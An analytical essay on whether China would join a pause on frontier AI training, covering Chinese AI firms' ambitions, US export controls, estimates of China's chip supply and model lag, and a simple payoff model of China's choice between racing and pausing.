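Several company heads are much more ambitious than the plans. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a commercial reason for making AGI the company's ultimate goal. Wages make up about half of the world's economic output, Wu said, so a system with most human abilities would create the world's largest industry. In September 2025 Wu went further in a keynote titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence," which sent Alibaba's shares sharply higher, according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. With investors to impress, Wu may have exaggerated how much of Alibaba's work is aimed at superintelligence.

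Liang has given the most detailed account of how to get there. In July 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu published a transcript of remarks Liang is said to have made to investors in May. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and software produced it from a recording that Huxiu did not hear, so individual phrases may be wrong. According to the transcript, DeepSeek is now working on agents, and the next step is continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from experience after its training. Models would then begin to improve themselves, and capable robots would come last. Liang expects models to keep improving as they get larger and says DeepSeek hasn't found the limit because it lacks the compute.

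A training pause would therefore stop most of what DeepSeek exists to do. The company also seems willing to give up money for its goal. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reports the same priorities, citing the Chinese outlet Yicai. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) contrasts Liang's restraint with the usual behavior of technology founders. Liang would probably be harder to win over with new markets than an executive who mainly wanted to sell software.

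Other companies have begun to talk about self-improvement. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea." jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a different approach, in which machines would improve by acting in the physical world. If that worked, a treaty based only on training compute might miss some of the progress.

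But Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to reach it. Costigan thinks the government has signaled that companies may pursue AGI, but that it should not become the country's only approach to AI. Liang, Wu and Yang would dislike a pause because of their ambitions, but they wouldn't decide whether China joined one.

### How much a pause would cost

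If Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy, a pause would do it little harm and might even help. If the best models stopped improving, companies would compete more on price and on how quickly customers could put models to use. China has advantages in that competition. VandeHei cites an estimate that it will add almost six times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States over the next five years, and China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. American companies that charge a premium for having the best model would lose more from a pause.

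But a government with these priorities has little reason to ask for a pause. If China's leaders see AI as a useful industrial technology, a pause would mean accepting inspections and some lost progress to prevent a disaster they don't expect. Leaders who thought superintelligence was close would see much more value in stopping, especially since the United States would probably build it first, but they would also be giving up their own chance to build it. So the evidence that China isn't racing weakens the claim that it would lose too much from a pause, but does not show that Beijing would want one.

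According to jacquesthibs, Chinese companies expect AGI but not superintelligence. That belief would be especially bad for a pause, because someone who holds it expects enormous profits and sees little danger that a system will escape human control. If China's leaders shared this view, they would have a strong reason to continue and only a weak reason to stop.

### Growth, military power and sovereignty

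China's economic problems make its leaders reluctant to give up any new source of growth. The population has shrunk for four years in a row, youth unemployment is about 19%, and house prices have been falling for five years. The State Council expects the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth by 2030. A pause of a year or two would hardly affect that growth, because most companies have yet to make full use of the models already available to them. A pause lasting decades, as MIRI proposes, would reduce growth far more, because China would also miss the gains from every better model it might have trained.

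China's military also wants AI. The 2017 plan aimed to use it to "elevate national defense strength," and the new five-year plan prioritizes what the Chinese military calls "intelligentised" warfare, including autonomous systems, according to the defense publisher Janes. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argued in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* in 2025 that the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, with little or no connection to the military. Even if he is right, anyone, including the military, can download many of those models. During a training pause, Chinese and American forces could both keep using existing models, but Chinese generals would worry about being stuck with weaker ones than their rivals had.

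Beijing also cares about sovereignty, and its five-year plan calls for an AI industry that doesn't depend on the United States. China could accept an equal limit on training without giving up that independence, but MIRI's proposed limits on chip research would threaten it.

### Why China gives its models away

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning free to download and run. The government has encouraged this for years. Openness was one of the 2017 plan's basic principles, and the AI Plus document tells universities to consider giving students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. The manufacturing policy aims for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

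The companies release their models openly partly to cope with scarce compute. A company that can't serve millions of customers from its own data centers can let them run its model elsewhere, and Sun considers it rational to give the model away and compete on efficiency. Liang also thinks openness gives staff a sense of achievement and holds the team together, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化*. According to the Huxiu transcript, DeepSeek would release even its strongest future models. It sets its prices to recover hardware costs in ten months, and those prices are too low for other companies to profit from hosting the same model.

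The policy has won China a large share of the market on OpenRouter, where developers choose among AI models. In September 2026, five of the six most popular models there came from Chinese companies. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing hopes to become the dominant AI power by getting the world to use its systems, even if others have more powerful ones. A programmer who builds a product on a Chinese model may stay with it for years, and foreign governments that rely on such models may be more willing to adopt Chinese standards.

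A pause that limited only training would leave existing models in circulation and stop American companies from pulling further ahead, so China might well keep its share. Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors might also require restricting the release of model weights. That would directly undermine China's strategy, so Beijing could find it harder to accept than a limit on training.

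### Control, stability and the fear of an American breakthrough

The Communist Party's desire for control gives it some reason to limit AI. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and license it for public use. So Beijing has already slowed the release of important products for political reasons. In September 2026 the intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten "political security, institutional security and ideological security."

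These worries are mostly about what people do with AI, and the party can deal with many of them by licensing products and censoring their output. Angela Zhang, a law professor, describes Chinese practice as "trigger-based regulation," in which regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears, whereas supporters of a pause want governments to act before then. The party also expects AI to strengthen its hold on power. The 2017 plan sought systems that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and described AI as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability.

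Unemployment is a more awkward problem, because the AI adoption Beijing wants could put people out of work. VandeHei says China doesn't worry much about white-collar job losses or about AI that threatens humanity. The AI Plus document suggests otherwise on jobs, since it directs officials to assess the risks to employment and steer investment toward work that AI might create. But slowing adoption would address job losses more directly than a pause in frontier training.

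VandeHei's claim about threats to humanity also looks too strong after November 16, 2026, when *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view. Still, it shows that a central party publication can discuss superintelligence as a danger to everyone. Chinese leaders would have to believe in that danger before they gave up much to prevent it.

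Fear of an American breakthrough could persuade them sooner. ChinaTalk's article on self-improvement accepts as reasonable a prediction that the United States leads in automating AI research and will soon extend its lead rapidly. Triolo argued that neither country would let the other reach AGI first without responding. If Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI and were using chips made in Taiwan to get there, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered. A pause would be a far less damaging way to prevent that breakthrough. In 2025 Triolo doubted that Chinese officials had thought through the American idea that whoever builds AGI first will gain a decisive advantage. Amodei's proposals to widen the American lead have since given them a good reason to do so.

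## How large China's AI chip shortage is

China has access to about 5 to 14 percent of the world's AI computing power, depending mainly on whether one counts smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its own factories contribute much less. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Yet published estimates put the best Chinese models only three to eight months behind the best American ones.

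### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of AI chips as powerful as Nvidia's 2020 A100, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The ban covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with each other, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold China the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the chips they replaced. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 237,000 of these chips bought by Chinese companies before the United States banned them too in October 2023.

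The 2023 rules limited arithmetic speed much more tightly. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read its memory). That made it poor for training but good for inference (running a finished model for users). China bought about 1.5 million H20s.

The Trump administration changed course on the H20 twice in 2025. In April, during a tariff fight, it required Nvidia to get a license to sell the chip in China, which stopped the sales. In July it promised to grant the licenses, and officials claimed that the ban had been negotiating leverage all along, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Rules issued in January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as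 Nvidia sells in the United States. That could mean as many as 2 million chips, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026).

During these years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not buy, often in data centers in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this on November 16, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers of advanced AI chips now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," or about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training cluster uses. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days from November 19, when the rule took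 effect, to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses to sell advanced chips to buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, because the department thinks chips sold there are especially likely to end up elsewhere. The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's Treasury was therefore drafting new chip restrictions while he led the AI talks with China.

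### Why China makes too few chips

China has trouble making enough of both the logic in AI chips, which does the arithmetic, and the stacks of fast memory that supply the logic with data.

Chipmakers print the logic with light, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep those machines out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines that can't draw such fine lines in one exposure, so it exposes the same layer several times with different parts of the pattern. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as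 SMIC's through 2030.

Yield is the share of chips that work. If fatal defects fall at random on a silicon wafer, with an average of *D* per square centimeter, a piece of area *A* has none with probability e^(−*DA*), so yield falls exponentially as area increases. Huawei's 910C, its best chip of 2025, used two logic pieces of about 665 square millimeters each, while the new Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26 percent of the larger pieces would work and 45 percent of the smaller ones. Smaller pieces also do less arithmetic, and McGuire notes that the 950's specified processing power is lower than the 910C's. He suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910C's logic pieces. TSMC made nearly three million pieces for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls.

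The worst shortage in 2026 is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the logic chip. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 will have Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the remaining 510,000 will depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of 2026.

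### How the chips compare

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, at 4 terabytes per second versus 8. If the 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, and the B300 about $40,000, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar. So Huawei's chip is much more competitive for inference, which often depends on bandwidth, than for training.

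At slightly higher numerical precision, the 950DT has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The real gap is probably wider than these specifications suggest because Nvidia's software is more mature. Huawei partly compensates by wiring more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but this approach requires many more of the chips that China is short of.

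### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies own or can use. A second ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work and reached almost the same total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in detail. The table gives central estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges where the analysts published them.

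| Source of compute | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 (560,000 to 1.1 million) | Chips from Huawei and nine smaller makers to date |
| Legal imports | 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000) | Nvidia and AMD chips bought since 2020, without pending H200 orders |
| Smuggled chips, ChinaTalk | 452,000 (193,500 to 1.3 million) | Restricted chips brought into China through 2025 |
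| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | The same, with a larger share of Nvidia's newest chips |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | Chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies use remotely |
| Total, ChinaTalk | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | All four sources, with ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling |
| Huawei's output in 2026, Epoch AI | 880,000 | One year's production, not included in the total |

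ChinaTalk's total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. Other published shares are lower because they exclude some chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's figure falls to about 9 percent, so the three estimates agree fairly well.

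The estimated gap also depends heavily on how chips are counted. An older count in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which treated weak and strong chips the same, put the United States at 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China at 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. Phillips-Robins and Tan weight chips by performance and get a ratio of between nine and twelve to one.

The number of chips smuggled into China is very uncertain because investigators find only some of the smuggling. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them from one case in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. As a separate check, Juniewicz compares the trade records of China and Malaysia in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server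 imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates from its own data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so that would be equivalent to about a million H100s. This is within Epoch AI's range but well above its median, perhaps partly because the newer estimate covers most of another year.

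Rented chips are the largest source and the least certain. ChinaTalk seems too pessimistic in arguing that the delay in sending data to distant countries will probably keep Chinese companies from using them for large training runs. During training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building. The November rule's stated aim is to hinder training, so the officials who wrote it evidently thought rented chips were useful for that purpose. If officials enforce the rule strictly, China could lose access to more than a third of ChinaTalk's total.

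The compute one company can use for a single training run matters most at the frontier, and national totals don't show it. CSIS argues that China, even with far fewer chips overall, could match the largest American clusters by gathering its chips in one place. China does not appear to have done this with domestically made chips. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

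### McGuire's 2 percent

In May 2026 McGuire wrote that China would produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms that year. He didn't show his calculation there, but the figure probably comes from his earlier article comparing Huawei with Nvidia. His median case had Huawei making a million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 6.75 million. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output would fall from just under 3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 1 percent in 2027. In a more generous case, with twice as many Huawei chips, it would be 4 percent in 2026.

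Epoch AI estimates the share at nearly 4 percent, or 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, and thinks it could be as high as 6 percent. Its estimate differs from McGuire's mainly because it expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, which agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. McGuire's chip count now looks too low.

But Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia alone, while McGuire's claim covers all US firms. Google's AI chips added about 3 million H100-equivalents in the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Including them lowers Huawei's share to about 3.4 percent. Adding the smaller Chinese makers raises China's share, because Huawei accounts for about three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. By ChinaTalk's figures, all the AI chips China had made by early 2026 came to about 5 percent of what everyone else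 had made, although ChinaTalk took its Huawei numbers from Epoch AI.

A share of 3 or 4 percent is therefore more likely than 2 percent. McGuire's broader point holds either way, because American companies would still produce at least 25 times as much as China. But the figure is easy to misuse because it covers only chips made in China, which provide less than a third of the compute that China can use.

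### Why few H200s have reached China

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan. Nvidia was still preparing its first exports that month. ChinaTalk left the orders out of its count because it could not confirm them and they seemed to be held up by regulators. There were therefore few confirmed purchases, even though the companies apparently wanted the chips.

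One explanation is that Beijing discourages its companies from buying American chips. When Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. That September, China's internet regulator banned ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies from buying and testing another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us*. Energy efficiency rules from 2024 also forbid H20s in new data centers, though they may not be enforced. These restrictions create customers for Huawei and its domestic rivals. Chinese suppliers held 41 percent of the country's AI server market after a surge in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*.

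McGuire instead thinks China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get permission to buy something better, because China was too short of compute to turn down any American chip for long. Trump did approve a better chip, the H200, within months. But if the refusal was only a tactic, Beijing should have let the H200 in once Washington offered it, unless it was holding out for a still better chip.

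Rhodium Group argued in 2025 that supporting Huawei also gets China better American chips if Washington allows more advanced exports whenever Chinese chips improve. It also found that Chinese developers strongly preferred Nvidia's chips, mainly for the software, but were hedging in case the United States cut them off again. The most likely explanation is that Chinese companies want Nvidia's H200s but their government is limiting how much they rely on them. American licensing delays may also have contributed.

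### How far behind the models are

The shortage has delayed at least one major Chinese model. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips had delayed training of its next model, and that most of DeepSeek's inference still ran on Western hardware. In a December 2025 technical paper, DeepSeek again described access to compute as its biggest constraint.

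Estimates of the capability gap range from about three to eight months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on December 3 the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. McGuire's figure in May was eight months.

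These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity, where American models had improved very quickly in 2026. McGuire did not say which models or tests he used. The estimates were also made at different times, and a single major release on either side can change the gap by months. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week after Epoch AI's estimate and five months after McGuire's. Raschka's comparison leaves out any stronger models that American companies have built but not released, so the gap between the laboratories themselves could be wider than three months.

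All three estimates are smaller than the chip shortage alone would suggest. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. If the largest Chinese runs had a tenth of the compute of American ones and grew at the same rate, they would reach today's American level in about 19 months (log 10 / log 4.2 = 1.6 years). But Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. A Chinese company that kept up with these methods would therefore increase its effective compute about 12.6-fold a year, which shortens the lag to 11 months. This calculation is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large their biggest runs are.

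Chinese developers also save compute when they serve users, which leaves more chips free for training. They process many requests together, so the chip reads the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch. They split the work between chips, with some processing the user's prompt and others generating the answer. Huawei designed one version of the Ascend 950 for processing prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating answers.

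Distillation probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. A company that trains on an American model's answers can skip much of the expensive trial and error that went into producing them. It can't copy a model it can't query, so distillation keeps a follower close behind but doesn't help it take the lead. It may also improve benchmark scores more than performance on unfamiliar work, in which case Raschka's three-month estimate would be too low.

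McGuire thinks much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. Using his 2 percent figure, the same rough calculation gives a gap of about 18 months if China could use only chips it made itself. The gap would take years to grow that large, because the chips China already has will keep working.

### When supply might catch up

China's chip targets mostly concern self-sufficiency. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. James (2026) reports in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that a draft government plan would spend $295 billion on the grid, with 80 percent of the chips made in China. The projected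 date is 2028, but James warns that chip output may be too low to meet it. China could reach either percentage and still be very short of compute, since buying fewer foreign chips also raises the domestic share.

Catching up with American supply is much harder, and Epoch AI does not expect it before 2030. China's memory makers are expanding quickly, so Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two 2028 advantages gives a gap of about 100-fold, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could be around 1 percent of Nvidia's that year if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. Even with smuggled HBM equal to ten times China's domestic supply, the share would be about 11 percent.

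Huawei hopes to get around the limits of its lithography by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its first AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack logic that TSMC has made with a much finer process. Meanwhile, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Nvidia grows at that rate, Huawei would have to increase its output about 5.6-fold every year to match it by 2030, but in 2026 it will only roughly double the number of chips it makes.

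Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* is much more optimistic, predicting that Chinese AI chips will catch up in 2027 or 2028. The firm cites Huawei's revenue from these chips, which rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. But TSMC made many of the logic dies in those chips, and Huawei can't count on getting more of them. Epoch AI's forecast is more convincing because it tracks the supply of each part.

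The biggest uncertainty after 2030 is whether China can build its own EUV machines. CSIS described reports that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed for volume production by 2027. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to succeed until after 2030. A contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks there is a serious chance that China would then overtake the United States in compute.

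Washington could ease the shortage much sooner by allowing chip exports. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than its own chipmakers could produce annually until 2028 or 2029. Washington could also make the shortage worse. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators want to make the Netherlands and Japan match US limits on chipmaking equipment. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group considers both a deal with Beijing and strict enforcement, and expects an outcome between the two. For the next two or three years, American decisions about licenses and enforcement will probably affect China's supply of compute more than anything SMIC or Huawei can do.

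## How the chip shortage changes China's incentive to accept limits

The chip shortage lowers China's chances of winning an AI race, which should make it more willing to end one. But the shortage also makes some kinds of pause less attractive, because a country that stops while short of chips may stay behind. It helps an American negotiator only if the agreement would leave China better off than racing and probably losing.

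### Leverage, lock-in and patience

McGuire, the main advocate of the leverage argument, sees three ways for Washington to change Beijing's attitude to AI safety. It could loosen the export controls and hope China behaves well, wait for an AI crisis as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis, or apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls. He favors maximum pressure, arguing that if Chinese leaders saw a wide and growing gap and thought American AI endangered them, they would want an agreement that put even modest limits on it. He also argues that they would be more likely to comply, because they would expect better American models to expose any cheating.

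Some people who want both a pause and export controls make a similar point about bargaining. They argue that countries normally give up weapons as part of a treaty, not before signing one, and that if Washington first let China buy all the chips it wanted, Beijing would be well placed to race and have less reason to stop. Critics answer that an agreement also needs trust, which is scarcer than leverage, and that new restrictions reduce it. Neither Biden nor Trump has offered to lift the controls in exchange for a pause.

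A country that is falling behind could also respond in ways other than signing an agreement. Triolo argued in The Cairo Review that anyone who expects to isolate China until it accepts an American bargain is in for "a rude awakening," and he feared that Beijing might act against Taiwan instead. He also thought the controls would prevent any progress on international safety rules. The 2026 talks count somewhat against that prediction, since China joined them even though Washington kept chips off the agenda.

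According to the lock-in argument, the same weakness would instead lead China to refuse a freeze, because a freeze would make second place permanent. Chinese critics came close to making this argument in September 2026, when Qi's article described Amodei's essay as an effort to protect the American lead. That was a fair reading, since Amodei had promised that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI."

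According to McGuire, Chinese military strategists draw a similar lesson from the Cold War, writing that Soviet concessions in arms talks weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. China's nuclear history also fits this argument. In 1963 it refused to join the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which would have stopped it from testing its first bomb in the atmosphere the next year. It signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, after finishing its last series of tests. None of this settles how Beijing would judge a freeze on AI, because the Chinese critics did not compare a permanent gap of a few months with losing the race outright.

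The patience argument is that China refuses limits now because it expects to have enough chips of its own later. Export controls may even hasten that self-sufficiency. Liu and Lee (2026) argue in *Strategic Stalemates* that the controls often increase China's self-reliance and research spending, the reverse of what Washington intended.

Waiting for better domestic chips makes sense for China only if it can still compete in AI once it has them. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia before 2030, which is a long wait if Amodei is right about how fast AI is improving. A Chinese government willing to wait might even welcome a pause, because American models would stop advancing while China built its chip factories. It would object to the MIRI draft, which restricts research on chipmaking, but a pause on training alone that lasted into the 2030s could suit it well.

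Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) casts doubt on the leverage argument in another way. It argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because smugglers evade the controls and developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. It adds that a country can gain as much from spreading AI through its economy as from building the best model. The article mostly discusses whether the controls can slow China down, not whether China would trade something to have them lifted. But if the controls slow China less than the chip numbers suggest, they also give Washington less to bargain with.

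### A simple model of China's choice

A short calculation helps to show where these arguments disagree. Suppose China compares the value of racing with the value of joining a pause:

Racing = (1 − *r*)[*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*] + *rD*

Pausing = (1 − *s*)*S* + *sD*

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | China's chance of catching up and leading if both countries race | 0.40 or 0.15 |
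| *W* | Value to China of leading | 100 |
| *L* | Value to China of trailing when the race ends | 20 |
| *D* | Value to China of a disaster, such as loss of control | −100 |
| *r* | Chance of disaster in a race | 0.10 |
| *s* | Chance of disaster under a pause | 0.02 |
| *S* | Value of China's position under the pause | Depends on the terms |

The values are illustrations, not estimates. Nobody knows what Chinese leaders think *p* is. China's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to it because China's models trail by much less than its chip supply does.

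If China has a 40 percent chance of catching up (*p*), racing is worth 0.9 × (40 + 12) − 10 = 36.8. A pause is worth 0.98*S* − 2, so China should accept one only if *S* is at least 39.6. If the chip shortage cuts *p* to 15 percent, racing is worth 0.9 × (15 + 17) − 10 = 18.8, and the minimum *S* falls to 21.2. With these values, each percentage point off *p* lowers the minimum by about 0.7, which illustrates the leverage argument.

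A freeze might still fall short of the lower minimum China would accept. If it left China as badly off as losing the race, *S* would be 20, and China would accept only if it thought its chance of catching up was below about 13 percent. *S* could be even lower if Washington kept denying China chips. Chinese companies would then have fewer chips than their American rivals for running existing models, and American companies could keep adding chips to use when the pause ended.

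Losing the race could be worse for China than being frozen in second place. A freeze would hold China a few months behind at today's level of AI, while the winner of a race might have systems far more powerful than today's. Suppose Chinese leaders valued losing at 0 instead of 20. At a 15 percent chance of catching up, a freeze would then have to be worth only 5.6 for them to accept it, and even a poor freeze would be worth that much. Whether leverage or lock-in is the better argument therefore depends largely on how much worse Beijing thinks losing would be than staying where it is.

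The leverage argument also depends on how the pause affects China's long-run chances. If the pause merely postponed the race and left each side's odds unchanged, *S* would equal the value of an ordinary race without a disaster, which is 52 when *p* is 0.40 and 32 when it is 0.15. China would gain 12.2 from pausing in the first case and 10.6 in the second. It would want the pause either way, because the pause lowers the chance of disaster, but the shortage would slightly reduce its incentive. So the controls give Washington leverage only if the agreement offers China something that does not shrink as its chances of winning fall.

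The shortage's effect also depends on how much more China values leading than trailing. The experts in Chen's article criticized American politicians for viewing AI through a "winner-takes-all lens," and much of China's official planning is about using AI rather than leading in it. Suppose leading were worth 60 to China and trailing 40. China would then accept a deal worth at least 35.9 at the higher *p* and 31.3 at the lower one, so the shortage would hardly change its position. But a government with these values should also find a freeze tolerable, since trailing is worth 40 to it.

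Fear of disaster could reduce what China would demand for accepting limits about as much as the chip shortage does. With the original values and a 40 percent chance of catching up, raising the chance that a race ends in disaster from 10 to 20 percent cuts that demand from 39.6 to 24.1. American officials could therefore get much of the effect of McGuire's strategy by persuading Chinese leaders that loss of control is more likely than they think. That may be difficult, because *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate even a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

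So far the calculation assumes that the United States would keep its word. Suppose Beijing saw a 20 percent chance that American companies would secretly go on training. China would have stopped in the meantime, so its position might be worth 10, less than if it had raced and lost. Replacing *S* with 0.8*S* + 2 raises the price from 21.2 to 24.0 at the lower *p*, and from 39.6 to 47.0 at the higher one. (Secret training would also raise the chance of disaster, which the sum ignores.)

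Advocates of building trust are right that suspicion makes Beijing less willing to accept limits, but in this example the chip shortage increases its willingness by more. If tighter controls cut *p* from 0.40 to 0.15 and also made Beijing suspicious, the suspicion would cancel the effect of the cut only if Beijing thought cheating was about 62 percent likely. If the controls cut *p* by less, less suspicion would be enough to cancel the effect.

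### Four ways to design the limits

The same government could accept one kind of limit and reject another. The next table gives an assumed value of *S* for each design. The order of these values matters more than their exact size. The risk of American cheating, at the level just described, would not change any of the answers.

| Design | Assumed *S* | China's answer if *p* is 0.15 | China's answer if *p* is 0.40 | What the United States would give up |
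|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, with chips still denied | 15 | Refuse | Refuse | Further progress, but not its lead |
| Equal cap on training compute | 30 | Accept | Refuse | The benefit of larger training runs |
| Capability ceiling | 35 | Accept | Refuse | Its lead in models, once China reached the ceiling |
| Limits in exchange for chip access | 50 | Accept | Accept | Part of its lead in chips as well |

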